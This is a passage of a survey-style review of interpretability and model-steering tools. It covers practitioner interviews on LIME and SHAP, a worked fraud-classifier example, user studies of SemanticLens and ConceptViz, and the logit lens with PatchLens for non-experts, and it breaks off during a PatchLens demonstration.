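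Every test for side effects also has to run again, and the code may need changes. For example, GPT-2 and Llama use different names for their layers. The *nnterp* library (Dumas, 2025) gives the parts of more than 50 model variants the same names, so one script works on all of them. When it loads a model, it also checks that an intervention changes the output. These checks matter because a library update can break an experiment without warning. One version of Hugging Face's library began to return a layer's activations directly instead of inside a list-like container. Code that took the first item used to get the activations for the whole batch, but could now get only those for the first text. Dumas says the change caused silent bugs in many experiments, and that nnterp's checks detected it on the first day.

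The contrasting sentences and test questions are still useful after a change of model, so repeating the work takes less effort than doing it the first time. But a developer who relies on a prompt can paste it into the new model and see within minutes whether it still works. A developer who steers a model can put off the work by staying with the old one, but will fall further behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the closed models when its weights came out, and 93 days behind a month later.

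### What is still in the way

By late 2026, a team that already runs an open-weight model on vLLM can add a constant steering vector for one customer with little loss of speed. In 2024, it would probably have had to modify the engine or accept the performance of research code. Conditional steering still takes more engineering, and the work required after each change of model has become only slightly easier. The largest obstacle, which plug-ins can't affect, is that a company renting a closed model would have to switch to a weaker one and host it.

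These plug-ins seem to have attracted little interest, which suggests that slow software was not the main thing holding people back. In August 2026 the GitHub repository for IBM's *vLLM.hook* had 154 stars, which programmers use as bookmarks, while vLLM's had over 86,000. Stars are a crude measure of interest, and the plug-in was only months old. But vLLM's users also had an alternative, because the engine already supports LoRA without a plug-in. A team that wants different behaviour for different customers can train a small adapter for each customer and select it with the request.

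## What do practitioners say they need from interpretability tools?

In interviews and surveys since 2020, people who build or use models say their difficulties with interpretability tools are mostly in working out what has gone wrong, judging whether an explanation is correct, convincing colleagues and deciding what to do next. Slow software is only a small part of what they describe. Nearly all of this evidence concerns tools that explain a model's output without changing the model. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about research on how people read interpretability output in general. But the studies still show what happens when working teams try to adopt a method from research.

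Two attribution methods, LIME and SHAP, come up most often. LIME scores the parts of an input by making many slightly altered copies of the input, recording how the prediction changes and fitting a simple model to the results. SHAP divides the prediction among the parts of the input, using a formula from game theory for sharing credit fairly within a team.

### Builders, breakers and consumers

Hong, Hullman and Bertini interviewed 22 people at 20 companies for *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020). The companies were in fields such as banking, health care, transport and social media, and most of the people interviewed were data scientists or machine-learning engineers. The researchers recruited through acquaintances and referrals, and looked for people who had dealt with interpretability or had to explain their models to others, so the sample leaves out teams that never think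 about the subject.

Hong and colleagues sort the people who work with a model into three roles. Builders develop the model. Breakers, such as doctors, product managers and auditors, look for faults in it, often without knowing much machine learning. Consumers, such as a bank's sales staff, use its output. One person can have more than one role.

More than half of the interviewees described discussions with people in other roles, whereas interpretability researchers tend to picture one person studying one model. At some companies, builders and auditors write a document before any model exists, explaining each input and why it is legal to use. One data scientist in finance had spent years giving internal auditors plots and explanations that they could pass on to their superiors. In return, the auditors gave the data scientist's team more freedom in its choice of models.

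Builders spent much of their time on test cases and on comparing models. Many called comparison essential, yet Hong and colleagues found no established method or common set of tools for it. Many had also tried LIME or SHAP and were generally uneasy about them. One found LIME "highly volatile", with results that depended on the random seed. The same person found SHAP consistent but still regarded its scores as estimates.

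Problems often appeared only after a model was deployed, and the model was not always the cause. One interviewee had asked a colleague to check a model's parameters, and the colleague said to use the same ones as last time. When something later broke, the hardest part was telling whether the fault was in the model or in the software around it. An engineer who starts by changing activations could lose days when the problem is in the data feed.

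Some consumers wanted to change something, but rarely the model itself. Bank sales staff wanted to know how to turn a declined loan into an accepted one. Doctors wanted to know which aspects of a patient's condition they could alter. A user-experience researcher came closest to asking for interventions, wanting to "perturb" the black box and find out what it would do in other situations. A person can answer many such questions by changing the input, without touching the model's internals.

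### Planted faults in a census model

Interviews reveal only the problems that people know they have. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched data scientists use interpretability tools. They first asked six data scientists about common problems in their jobs, then planted those problems in a dataset of 1994 US census records. They trained a model on this data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Eleven data scientists explored the model with an interpretability tool and a printed tutorial. Five used SHAP, and six used a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input, so a person can plot and inspect each one.

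| Problem | How the researchers built it in | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Data that change over time | Asked whether the 1994 model would work on current data | 10 of 11 |
| Too few examples to debug from | Asked for improvements based on 20 wrong predictions | 8 of 11 |
| Badly filled gaps | Set the age of 10% of high earners to 38, the average | 4 of 11 |
| The same information twice | Included education in two forms | 3 of 11 |
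| Arbitrary categories | Grouped weekly working hours into four broad bands | 3 of 11 |
| Duplicate labels | Gave federal employees three different job labels | 1 of 11 |

The two problems that most participants noticed were the ones the researchers asked about almost directly. To notice the others, participants had to spot something odd in a chart, such as a sudden jump in predicted income at age 38, and most did not. Every participant used a tool, so these counts can't show whether the tools helped or hindered them.

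Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Some trusted a tool because it produced charts and was publicly available. Participants leaned towards deploying the model even after noticing something suspicious, including when the researchers had replaced the explanations with nonsense. Experienced data scientists did this less.

The result makes every other study here harder to interpret, because people who do not realise they have misread a chart will not ask for a clearer one. Users' satisfaction with a tool is therefore weak evidence that it works.

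### Learning a method at work

Ashtari and colleagues (2023), in *From Discovery to Adoption*, studied how people come across a new interpretability method and start using it. Their 18 participants all worked with text at one large technology company. The participants' tasks varied, but they had nearly identical difficulties, which the researchers attribute to formulating the problem, the number of people an investigation involves, and the lack of standard practices across teams. After showing early design ideas to seven practitioners, the researchers concluded that even self-described experts are "perpetual intermediates" who benefit from regular teaching while they work.

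A single company can't represent the industry, but this finding probably applies even more strongly to interventions. An engineer who learned to make plain contrast vectors in 2023 would since have had to learn several newer methods to match the best published results, while one who learned SHAP would have had little to relearn.

For a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Diagnosing Failure Patterns in Large Language Models*, Beekman (2026) built a toolkit that combined test sets, quality scores and attribution methods but offered no interventions. Eight practitioners each had about half an hour to investigate a language model with it. Four examined a model that summarised scientific papers, and four examined one that simplified them.

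Seven of the eight participants ran a baseline before applying any deeper method. P1 (the thesis identifies participants by number) would normally have lowered the temperature, which controls how random the output is, but waited until there was a baseline to compare with. All eight combined several kinds of evidence before reaching a judgement, and six described comparing runs to see whether a change had made a difference.

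Six participants also got stuck on an unfamiliar score or method and needed outside help, for example from a chatbot. A definition was often not enough, because knowing what a score measured did not tell them what to do about it. P4 wanted to change the prompt and rerun only the sample that had gone badly, but the toolkit did not allow this. Everyone liked being able to save tags, notes and reports. P4 said that companies constantly ask for "documents, reports, and graphs".

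The thesis is limited because Beekman both designed the toolkit and analysed the sessions, the participants came through the supervisors' professional contacts, and half an hour is short for a difficult diagnosis. But the reliance on comparison matches what Hong and colleagues heard six years earlier from people in industry working on different models. *Visualizing Interpretability* (2025), a project based on a survey and interviews, found that interpretability researchers also have fragmented workflows and trouble connecting their tools.

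### Dissatisfied users of LIME and SHAP

Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 people who had used explanation methods on models that process text. Five worked at universities and ten in industry, one of them at a research laboratory. The researchers contacted 94 people and held the interviews from December 2023 to September 2024.

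All 15 participants had used methods like LIME and SHAP, and six had also used gradient-based methods, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input. Eleven of the 15 said the methods they used were not sufficient for their goals. Even if these 15 people had been a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 48% to 89%.

In the 34-person survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, by contrast, 26 said their method had helped significantly or moderately. The two results are compatible, because the teams asked different questions and a method can help with a project yet still fall short of what its user wanted.

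The reasons people wanted explanations are more relevant to interventions. By the paper's grouping, 13 of the 15 interviewees wanted to justify a model's decisions, usually to win users' trust or comply with regulations. Only six wanted to control or improve the model, although a few others mentioned debugging elsewhere in their interviews. A steering vector can change how a model treats an insurance claim, but it doesn't explain the decision to the customer. Even a perfect steering tool would not have given perhaps half of these people what they wanted.

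Academics and industry practitioners mostly used the same methods for the same reasons, though practitioners used simpler and more consistent terms. The industry interviewees complained that there is no agreed way to evaluate an explanation, that developers abandon software libraries, and that the usual methods need too much computing power for large language models. Explanations that made sense to engineers could also confuse clients, and explanations of medical text could confuse engineers who knew no medicine.

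When asked for solutions, the practitioners interviewed suggested well-maintained libraries, standard benchmarks, more efficient methods, clearer legal requirements and explanations written for particular readers. None of the suggestions listed in the paper involves changing a model's internals, but the interviewers asked about explanations, so this doesn't show that practitioners would reject the idea.

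### What people do with an explanation

Orgad and colleagues argue that researchers should judge interpretability by the concrete decisions and interventions it makes possible. Applying that standard requires knowing what people do after they read an explanation. For *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) showed mock-ups of AI software to nine doctors and five computer-science teachers and asked what they would do with the information on the screen. The doctors imagined using the software to help choose a drug dose, and the teachers imagined using it to help place students in courses.

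The researchers identified 12 categories of information and 60 types of action from these interviews. Most of the actions were mental, such as comparing the recommendation with one's own knowledge. The researchers counted about 2,190 of these, against 270 actions in the outside world and 200 within the software. When asked what action some information would lead to, one doctor answered, "I think I would trust the application more."

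Many of the outside actions involved other people, such as a pharmacist or another teacher. Participants most often mentioned information from outside the model, in sources they already trusted, like medical guidelines. They also wanted to know whom to contact about an error and how soon they would hear back. One doctor would wait 20 minutes for an answer to a medical question.

The doctors and teachers were describing what they would do, because the mock-up did not respond to clicks and no real patient or student was involved. Their jobs also differ from those of the engineers who maintain a model. The study still shows a problem with the standard that Orgad and colleagues propose, because an explanation may be useful even if it doesn't change the decision. For example, a doctor might read an explanation, call a pharmacist to check it, and then prescribe the recommended dose anyway.

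### A misbehaving classifier, from complaint to fix

An invented example shows where these needs arise in ordinary work. A bank uses a small open-weight language model to sort customer messages. Messages that the model rates at least 50% likely to report fraud go to the fraud team. The head of that team complains to an engineer that the model keeps missing fraud.

The complaint is too vague for any tool to investigate, so the engineer first has to make it more specific. The engineer collects 200 recent messages that reported fraud and finds that the model missed 60 of them. Of those 60, 54 came from the bank's phone app. The engineer can now ask why the model misses fraud reports sent from the app, and did not need an interpretability tool to reach that question.

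The engineer next checks whether the model is at fault. The engineer runs the same messages through the previous version, which also misses them, and then looks at what the app sends. The app adds the footer "Sent from the mobile app" to every message. For these checks, the engineer needs tools that fit the bank's existing code, so that the old model, the new model and the test messages can be used in one place.

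The engineer suspects the footer and runs SHAP on a message about a stolen card. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that only the word "stolen" and the footer affect the result. The model gives these probabilities of fraud:

| | Without the footer | With the footer |
|---|---|---|
| Without "stolen" | 30% | 10% |
| With "stolen" | 90% | 40% |

SHAP averages each part's effect over the orders in which the parts could be added. The footer lowers the probability by 20 points if it is added first and by 50 if it is added after "stolen", so its score is −35. The word "stolen" raises the probability by 60 points if it is added first and by 30 if it is added after the footer, so its score is +45. The two scores add up to 10, the difference between the 30% for a message with neither part and the 40% for the actual message.

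The engineer needs a way to check whether the footer caused the other misses, because a score of −35 on one message does not prove it. Deleting the footer from all 54 messages and rerunning them is enough. The model now catches 47 of them. The engineer also deletes the footer from 1,000 ordinary messages to make sure the model doesn't start raising false alarms.

The head of the fraud team can use a page that shows ten real messages and the model's decision on each, with and without the footer, but has no use for the number −35. The bank's auditors want a written record of the fault and the proposed change. Both need results they can read without knowing how SHAP works.

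Finally, the engineer has to choose a fix, and the SHAP score doesn't help with that choice. The engineer could delete the footer with one line of code before the model receives the message, fine-tune the model on more fraud reports from the app, or intervene on the model's activations to remove the footer's direction. The one-line change goes through the bank's normal code review, works with any future model and is easy to undo. The intervention would remove the same information at a less convenient point, and the engineer would have to test it for side effects and keep it working in the serving engine.

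The choice might be harder if the model missed reports written in a regional dialect, because there would be no footer to delete. Fine-tuning would be the usual remedy, but an intervention might be worth trying if the bank had only a few dozen examples. Someone would then have to decide who may alter the model's activations, and how far. Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that acting on an explanation is ill-posed until someone has defined which changes are feasible and authorised. Banks have such rules for code, but probably few have them for activations.

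### Which needs carry over to interventions

The needs in this example come from studies of attribution and related tools, so applying them to interventions takes some inference:

| Need | How it probably differs for interventions |
|---|---|
| A problem stated before anyone chooses a tool | More pressing, because building a steering vector requires examples with and without the unwanted behaviour |
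| Fit with existing code and reviews | Harder to meet, because the change runs inside the serving engine and a reviewer can't read a vector |
| Results that colleagues can read | Easier for the effect, which before-and-after replies show, but no easier for the reason behind it |
| A way to check quality | Easier for the intended effect and harder for side effects |
| A clear next action | Partly met, since an intervention is itself an action, but the user still has to know whether a simpler fix would do |

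The needs for a stated problem and readable results, and the habit of starting with a baseline, are the most likely to carry over to tools that edit or steer models, because they come from how organisations work and not from the mathematics of SHAP. A team that steers a model also has to agree on what is wrong and show that the change helped.

Other findings are specific to the tools studied. LIME is unstable because it samples randomly, and adding a fixed steering vector involves no such sampling. The high dissatisfaction among the people Dhaini and colleagues interviewed concerns methods that many of them used to justify decisions, so it is weak evidence about methods for changing behaviour. It is less clear whether the findings on over-trust apply to steering. A steered model's replies give users something concrete to judge, which may make them more critical than a chart would, but a component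 labelled "honesty" could mislead people at least as easily as a SHAP plot does.

People who have worked with a model's internals sometimes ask for ways to intervene on them. In a workshop that Lincroft and colleagues ran before designing their tool, philosophy graduate students used the logit lens, which only reads activations. Several said, unprompted, that they wanted a way to test whether the model actually used what they were seeing. Moshkovitz and colleagues also cite earlier research in which explanations without any means of control frustrated users.

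The tools can be hard to use even for practitioners who want to intervene. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) reports that a graph of a model's internal connections often overwhelmed users, who frequently relied on the person running the session to explain it. An engineer trying a new library usually has no expert there to help.

A study is under way that asks users about these methods. According to Northeastern University's *Participant Information Sheet for Exempt Research* (2025), Lincroft, Bell and two colleagues planned interviews of 15 to 30 minutes about people's experiences and difficulties with mechanistic interpretability. They do not appear to have published results yet. They planned to interview researchers in interpretability and other fields, so the results may reveal little about why engineers who build products have never tried these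 methods.

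## What happens when machine-learning experts are given steering controls?

In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) gave eight machine-learning researchers and engineers a tool that explains a model's predictions and lets users steer the model, and interviewed them as they used it. All eight corrected both errors they were assigned, although seven had never steered a model before. But the errors were easy to spot, and only one participant correctly understood what the steering control did.

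The tool, SemanticLens, is a web application from the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute in Berlin. Fraunhofer HHI (2025) had presented its method a year earlier as a way to work out what each neuron in a large model represents. The interview study's five authors all work at the institute, so they were testing their own tool.

### From an attribution score to a slider

The participants investigated errors made by CLIP, a model that matches images with text. To classify a picture, CLIP turns the picture and each candidate label into vectors. It then compares the direction of the picture's vector with that of each label's vector and converts the similarities into percentages.

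SemanticLens uses an SAE to split the picture's vector into components, following a method that Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, developed for CLIP. Their SAEs had 30,000 components, of which at most 64 could be active for any one picture. To name a component, the software averages the vectors of the pictures that activate it most and picks the closest label from a fixed list. It then gives each component an attribution score for the picture at hand:

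R = a · ∂y/∂a

Here a is the component's activation, y is the similarity between the picture and a label, and ∂y/∂a is how fast y changes with a. The product estimates how much y would drop if the component were switched off. The estimate may be inexact because the rate of change can vary as the activation falls to zero. It is fast to compute because the software can score every component without rerunning the model for each one.

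To find out what really happens, the user moves a slider m between −1 and 1 and runs the prediction again with the activation

a′ = a(1 + m)

For a component with an activation of 3.3, the slider has these effects:

| Slider m | New activation a′ | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | Switched off |
| −0.5 | 1.65 | Halved |
| 0 | 3.3 | Unchanged |
| 1 | 6.6 | Doubled |

This is a form of activation steering in which the steering strength is m times the component's current activation. The same slider position therefore steers more strongly in a picture where the component is more active. If the component is inactive, the slider does nothing, so a user can strengthen a concept that CLIP already detects in the picture but can't add a new one.

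### A doctor classified as a nurse

Labarta and colleagues divide an investigation into four steps, which they illustrate with a photograph of a female doctor:

1. Predict: the user selects the photograph, and CLIP gives "nurse" 53%, "doctor" 42% and "lab coat" 2%.
2. Review: the user looks through a table of components ranked by attribution. A "stethoscope" component scores 20.6 and a "woman" component scores 7.1. The user can also open example pictures that strongly activate each one.
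3. Hypothesise: the user suspects that CLIP prefers "nurse" because the person is a woman.
4. Test: the user sets the slider for "woman" to −1 and reruns the prediction. "Nurse" falls to 5% and "doctor" rises to 85%.

Before the change, CLIP rated "nurse" about 1.3 times as likely as "doctor". Afterwards, it rated "doctor" 17 times as likely as "nurse".

The "stethoscope" component had almost three times the attribution of "woman", but switching it off would probably have been less useful, because a stethoscope presumably supports "doctor" as well as "nurse". The user needs to know what separates the two labels, and an attribution score for one label doesn't measure that. The user therefore has to think about what the components mean and can't just start with the highest-scoring one.

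The test shows that the "woman" component pushed the model's answer for this picture towards "nurse", but switching the component off may not be a good repair. A photograph of a female nurse might produce similar scores, and the same slider setting could then change the correct answer, "nurse", to "doctor".

If SemanticLens takes its components from the same place as Dreyer and colleagues did, after the final transformer layer, the test also covers only the last part of CLIP's computation. By then the model has already detected a woman and a stethoscope, so moving the slider can show how CLIP uses these components to choose a label, but not how the earlier layers produced them.

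### Eight people and two errors

The participants worked on subjects including image generation, climate modelling and emotion recognition. Some had used SAEs and other explanation methods extensively, and others had used none. Each session lasted about 40 minutes, and the participants thought aloud as they worked.

The first task used two pictures with misleading text. The word "zebra" written over a banana made CLIP answer "zebra", and a name written over a view of Berlin misled it in the same way. The second task dealt with gender bias: CLIP labelled a female doctor a nurse and a female chief executive a secretary. The screen always showed the correct label.

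In each task, participants began with only the attribution scores, component labels and example pictures. The researchers turned on the sliders once a participant had started to form an explanation or had stopped making progress.

| Outcome | Misleading text | Gender bias |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the problem | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Identified the responsible component | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Corrected the prediction | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
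| Average number of attempts | 2.1 | 1.5 |

(One version of the paper misprints the last average as 1.3, but the eight individual counts give 1.5.)

The drop from 2.1 attempts to 1.5 could reflect people learning to steer quickly, an easier second task, or chance. Labarta and colleagues mention learning, but also point out that most participants found the second task easier, and everyone did it second. Five participants needed fewer attempts the second time, two needed more and one needed the same number. If each change were a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as five to two would occur about 45% of the time.

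Three participants corrected a prediction without finding the component behind the error. One of them, P7, never worked out that the written words were the problem, but found a setting that gave the right answer on the fourth attempt. The researchers reasonably regard this as evidence that steering lets people explore a model without a hypothesis. It also shows that a corrected prediction is weak evidence of a correct diagnosis, because someone who knows the right answer and can adjust dozens of active components has a good chance of eventually finding a combination that produces it.

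P2's solution to the first task shows this more clearly. P2 recognised that the text was misleading CLIP but didn't identify the component responsible, and instead turned up components related to bananas and cities. Turning up banana-related components will tend to favour the answer "banana" whatever caused the error.

### Reasoning and trust

Before the sliders were turned on, all eight participants reasoned about correlations between components and predictions. Afterwards, all eight completed at least one causal test, and six stated a hypothesis before intervening. The other two, P2 and P7, explored until something worked.

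The paper presents this as a shift from inspection to testing, but part of the shift was inevitable because the tool gave participants no way to run a causal test in the first phase. The more informative result is that six of them used the sliders to check a specific idea when they could have tried things at random.

Five participants volunteered doubts about what their tests had shown. P6 wondered whether the components were really independent. P5 called the link between the slider and the prediction a correlation, which is too cautious. P5 had moved the slider and nothing else had changed, so the slider did cause the new prediction for that picture, though it might not do the same for others.

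The participants' reasons for trusting the tool also changed. In the first phase, two people expressed strong trust, both because the explanations looked plausible. P4 said the explanations were consistent with the picture and the prediction. With the sliders on, six of the eight, including P4, based their trust on how the model responded to their changes. Three people said their trust also depended on further evidence. P2 wanted results for a full test set, and P5 would not rely on the method in medicine without robustness checks.

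Seeing how a model responds to a change is a better reason to trust an explanation than finding the explanation plausible. People who test an explanation should therefore be more likely to notice that it is nonsense than the data scientists whom Kaur and colleagues surveyed. But the SemanticLens study can't confirm this, because it included no deliberately wrong labels or misleading components, and every participant ended each task with a success. People who trusted the tool too much would have done just as well as people who trusted it the right amount.

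The figure of six out of eight is also rough. Even with a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 97%. The figure depends, too, on how the researchers sorted the interview answers into categories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggested the first set of categories, which the researchers then revised and applied themselves. They don't report checking whether two people working independently would have sorted the answers the same way.

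### The preference for switching components off

Seven of the eight participants tried to correct errors by suppressing a suspicious component. Only P2 and P5 amplified the components they wanted, and P5 did both. On the banana picture, P5 first suppressed the text components and then amplified the banana ones, which lowered "zebra" from 72% to 11% and raised "banana" to 80%.

The participants' preference for switching components off was mostly sensible, because this is usually the better way to find the cause of an error. Switching a component off tests whether the error depended on it, while turning one up can produce the right answer without revealing what went wrong.

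Labarta and colleagues suspect that the interface encouraged participants to suppress components rather than amplify them. The table ranks components by how much they contribute to the prediction, and in these tasks the prediction was wrong, so users would want to remove many of the top entries. The attribution formula is another reason to expect this, because each score estimates what will happen if the user switches off that component, which makes the table in effect a list of recommended suppressions. A table ranked by support for the correct label would probably have led more people to amplify. The study didn't include such a table, so it can't separate the effect of the ranking from the participants' own preferences.

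Some errors come from information the model failed to use. If CLIP misclassified a picture because it barely detected the relevant object, the useful component might be far down the table or missing from it. Suppressing the top entries might still change the answer, which could easily lead the user to blame the wrong component.

Participants relied more on the example pictures than on the labels. Seven found the pictures useful, and four found the labels confusing. This confusion is unsurprising because the software assigns each label from a fixed list, even when nothing on it fits. In their earlier work on CLIP, Dreyer and colleagues found that most components responded to pictures with little visible in common, though the more strongly active components tended to be clearer. They also found components for ideas missing from their list of labels, such as clip art and scenes from video games.

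### What participants thought the slider did

Only P8 understood that the slider multiplies a component's activation, so −1 removes it and 1 doubles it. Four participants thought they were adjusting the model's weights. P2 thought of it as fine-tuning, and P5 as some kind of contrast between concepts. The paper doesn't report what P1 thought, although P1 was the only participant with previous experience of steering.

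The misunderstanding did no harm in the study, because participants could see the new prediction immediately and try again. This let them correct the prediction for a picture without knowing how the slider worked.

Misunderstanding the slider could do harm at work. Someone who believes that it changes the weights may think they have fixed the model for every picture, when the change applies only to the current run. Someone who takes −1 to mean "the opposite of this concept" may expect that setting "woman" to −1 makes CLIP detect a man. And a user who doesn't know that the slider multiplies a component's activation may turn up a component whose activation is zero, see no change and wrongly conclude that the concept is irrelevant.

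The researchers suggest adding short explanations or animations to the interface. They haven't tested these, but the misunderstanding looks fairly easy to fix, since the rule is a single multiplication. The participants were machine-learning professionals, so other users would probably need at least as much help.

### Worries about side effects

Seven participants named at least one risk. Three worried that changing one component might affect others, two that steering too strongly could make the model worse overall, and three that a correction might work only for the image they were viewing. Most of the participants knew nothing about steering beforehand, but measurements of side effects in other models support all three concerns.

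If SemanticLens works on CLIP's final layer, switching off one component doesn't change the activations of the others, because no later layer recomputes them. But the components' directions overlap, so removing one can still raise or lower the scores of many labels, including labels unrelated to the error.

P8 suggested that the tool show a global score alongside each local fix, so that the user could decide whether "fixing this behavior locally" was "worth the global effects". Without such a score, a SemanticLens user can see the benefit of a change but not any harm it does to the model's other behavior.

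The defence against misleading text that Joseph and colleagues built for CLIP suggests what such a score might show. They switched off 495 of 49,152 components, which they chose by comparing average activations over many pictures with and without added words. Accuracy on three collections of pictures with misleading text rose from 66% to 72%, 63% to 67% and 54% to 79%, while accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, fell by 0.7 percentage points. A general repair for the first task's problem thus took hundreds of components and a large set of pictures and was still incomplete, whereas the participants needed about two attempts to correct their examples.

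Joseph and colleagues also compared their method with one that leaves CLIP's image processing unchanged and puts a learned token in front of each label. This alternative scored 73%, 66% and 83% on the same three collections, about as good as their method or slightly better. Dreyer and colleagues found that even rewriting the labels in the form "an image of…" made CLIP less vulnerable to written words. An engineer with this problem would probably try rewriting the labels first.

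### Harder errors and real jobs

The causes of both errors were visible in the pictures. A participant who saw "zebra" written on a banana could guess the cause before opening the table of components. P3 asked for a task where they "genuinely could not figure it out on their own". Labarta and colleagues agree that the perfect success rate is little evidence of how well people would handle subtler errors, such as those caused by texture or by patterns people can't see.

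An engineer could also investigate both errors by editing the pictures, without touching the model's internals. Covering the word on the banana and rerunning CLIP would test whether the word caused the first error. Replacing the doctor with a man in the same pose would test whether the doctor's gender caused the second. The study compares steering with looking at attributions, which can't test either explanation. It doesn't compare steering with editing the picture, which an engineer without SemanticLens would probably do.

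A harder case from earlier work at the same institute might have made a better test. Dreyer and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the vectors from a medical version of CLIP to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer. Attribution scores showed that two of the most influential components responded to a red or pink tint in the background, which the classifier treated as evidence against cancer. When the researchers added red to the test images, the classifier's accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%. A person looking at one misclassified image would have little reason to suspect its tint, so the components provided information that the image alone did not.

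To repair the classifier, the researchers retrained it on vectors with random amounts of the red direction added, so that redness was no longer a useful clue. After that, adding red reduced accuracy on melanomas by only about 5 points. The researchers used the model's internals to find the problem and design the repair, but the repair itself was a form of training.

The fixed order of the phases is another weakness. Everyone used attribution first and steering second, so participants had already studied the pictures and become familiar with the tool before the sliders appeared. Labarta and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain some of the changes they observed. Giving half of a larger group the sliders from the start and the other half only attributions would help separate the effect of steering from that of familiarity. Testing both halves on new pictures with the same fault would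 then show which understood the fault better.

### ConceptViz and a tool without steering

A year earlier, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptViz*, had tested a tool with steering controls for language models. It helps with an earlier stage of the work, finding a component worth steering. The version for Gemma-2-2B covers 26 layers with 16,384 components each, or about 426,000. A user types a concept, and the software compares it with automatically written descriptions of all the components and recommends a layer to search. The user can then examine components, try them on new text and compare the model's output at several steering strengths.

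In one example, a user looked for components related to plants. One component with a suitable description also responded strongly to a passage in which "plant" meant a factory. The user then steered the model as it continued a sentence about a beautiful garden. Turning the component up produced more text about plants, while turning it down moved the text towards feelings and the surroundings. Unlike SemanticLens, ConceptViz adds a multiple of the component's direction, so it can introduce a concept absent from the text.

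Twelve computer science students tried ConceptViz in 80-minute sessions that included 20 minutes of training. All had worked on research into language models and knew something about SAEs. They first looked for the component most relevant to "negative emotions", then explored a subject of their choice. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave the steering view an average of 4.58 and the overall workflow 4.67. The lowest usability rating, 4.33, was for ease of learning. One student said that users sometimes needed several attempts to find anything meaningful by steering.

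These ratings show that the students liked the tool, but the study doesn't report how many of them found a suitable component, and it didn't compare the tool with another. Li and colleagues acknowledge that guided tasks may not represent real research and that beginners might have more trouble. The SemanticLens study had fewer participants but recorded whether they corrected the errors and what they thought the slider did. The participants were all positive about steering, so a questionnaire about ease of use could easily have missed their confusion over the slider.

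People can also like tools of this kind that have no steering. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, asked five doctoral students who study interpretability to try SAEfarer, which shows how SAE components relate to a text classifier's predictions and errors. The students gave it an average of 79 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, which counts as "good". High ratings for a tool with steering are therefore weak evidence that the steering makes it useful.

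The SAEfarer participants did run into a problem that steering might have helped with. Some components responded in ways the students could not reproduce with their own test sentences, and the tool's rankings show only which components correlate with an error. One student thought the tool would be limited by the quality of the SAEs, which sliders would not have improved.

None of the three studies followed people using a tool in their own work. All 12 students said they would use ConceptViz again, but Li and colleagues don't report whether any of them did.

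## Can people outside machine learning run experiments on a model's internals?

People with no training in AI can carry out a single activation patch if someone builds them a suitable interface. No study has yet shown that they can plan a series of patches that supports a general conclusion, as a scholar in another field would need to. The most direct evidence comes from Lincroft and colleagues, who held a workshop for philosophers, built a browser tool called PatchLens in response, and then compared it with a popular teaching tool.

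### Reading an activation as words

PatchLens relies on the logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*. The lens applies the model's final scoring step to activations from earlier layers:

scores at layer ℓ = U · norm(h)

Here h is the activation after layer ℓ, norm is the rescaling the model applies before its final step, and U is the model's final scoring matrix. In the largest GPT-2, this calculation turns 1,600 numbers into 50,257 scores. The highest-scoring token is roughly what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. When GPT-2 was given the text "GPT-3, an aut", the early prediction was "oreceptor", which changed to the correct "oregressive" in later layers.

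The lens works in the middle of the network because each layer adds to a running total, so the activations tend to keep the same coordinates from layer to layer. The blog post points out that a network could rotate its activations at every layer and still make the same predictions, and the lens would then produce nonsense. The lens does fail on some models. In an example from *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), it gave nothing readable on GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. The paper's own method, which fits a correction for each layer, gave readable guesses earlier.

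Readable guesses can also be incomplete. In another of the blog's examples, GPT-2 had to repeat the word "plasma" from earlier in the text. The lens ranked the word low until the very last layers, although the model must have kept it in some form. So an activation can contain information that the lens doesn't show. Lincroft and colleagues used the plain lens anyway, because a fitted one has to be prepared separately for every model.

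### Thirteen philosophers and a code notebook

At a workshop during an AI summer school, thirteen philosophy graduate students worked through a Python notebook that applied the logit lens to Llama-3.1-8B, and then explored a question of their own. Ten finished, and nine of those found something potentially interesting.

One student looked for gender stereotypes with the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several layers ranked "steward" highly, but the model's final prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The high ranking of "steward" might reflect a stereotype about women in aviation, particularly if it was the start of "stewardess". The student was "not sure how I could use this to draw firm conclusions". That would have required testing many occupations, repeating the prompts with the sexes reversed, and having a rule for counting the results.

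Lincroft and colleagues conclude that the main barrier was designing experiments. Students easily thought of questions and wrote single prompts, but had trouble turning them into a test. One student generated more graphs than there was time to read. Coding was also a barrier, since even a simple question required several Python functions. Ten of the 13 students had little or no familiarity with heatmaps, the usual way to display the lens. Several said they trusted the technique because of their conversations with the instructors. Some also asked for a way to intervene.

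### Dragging the Eiffel Tower onto the Colosseum

PatchLens lets people outside machine learning run experiments on a model's internals without writing code. It displays each prompt as a grid, with a row for every token and a column for every layer, and each cell shows the lens's top prediction. Clicking a cell opens a longer list of predictions. Dragging a cell onto another prompt's grid, at the same layer, performs a patch. The model runs on NDIF's shared servers. An earlier web page from Google PAIR also explains patching to the public, but it uses fixed examples.

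Lincroft and colleagues demonstrate the tool with two landmarks and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct:

1. The learner runs the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", then a second prompt that names the Colosseum instead. The model predicts "Paris" for the first and "Rome" for the second.
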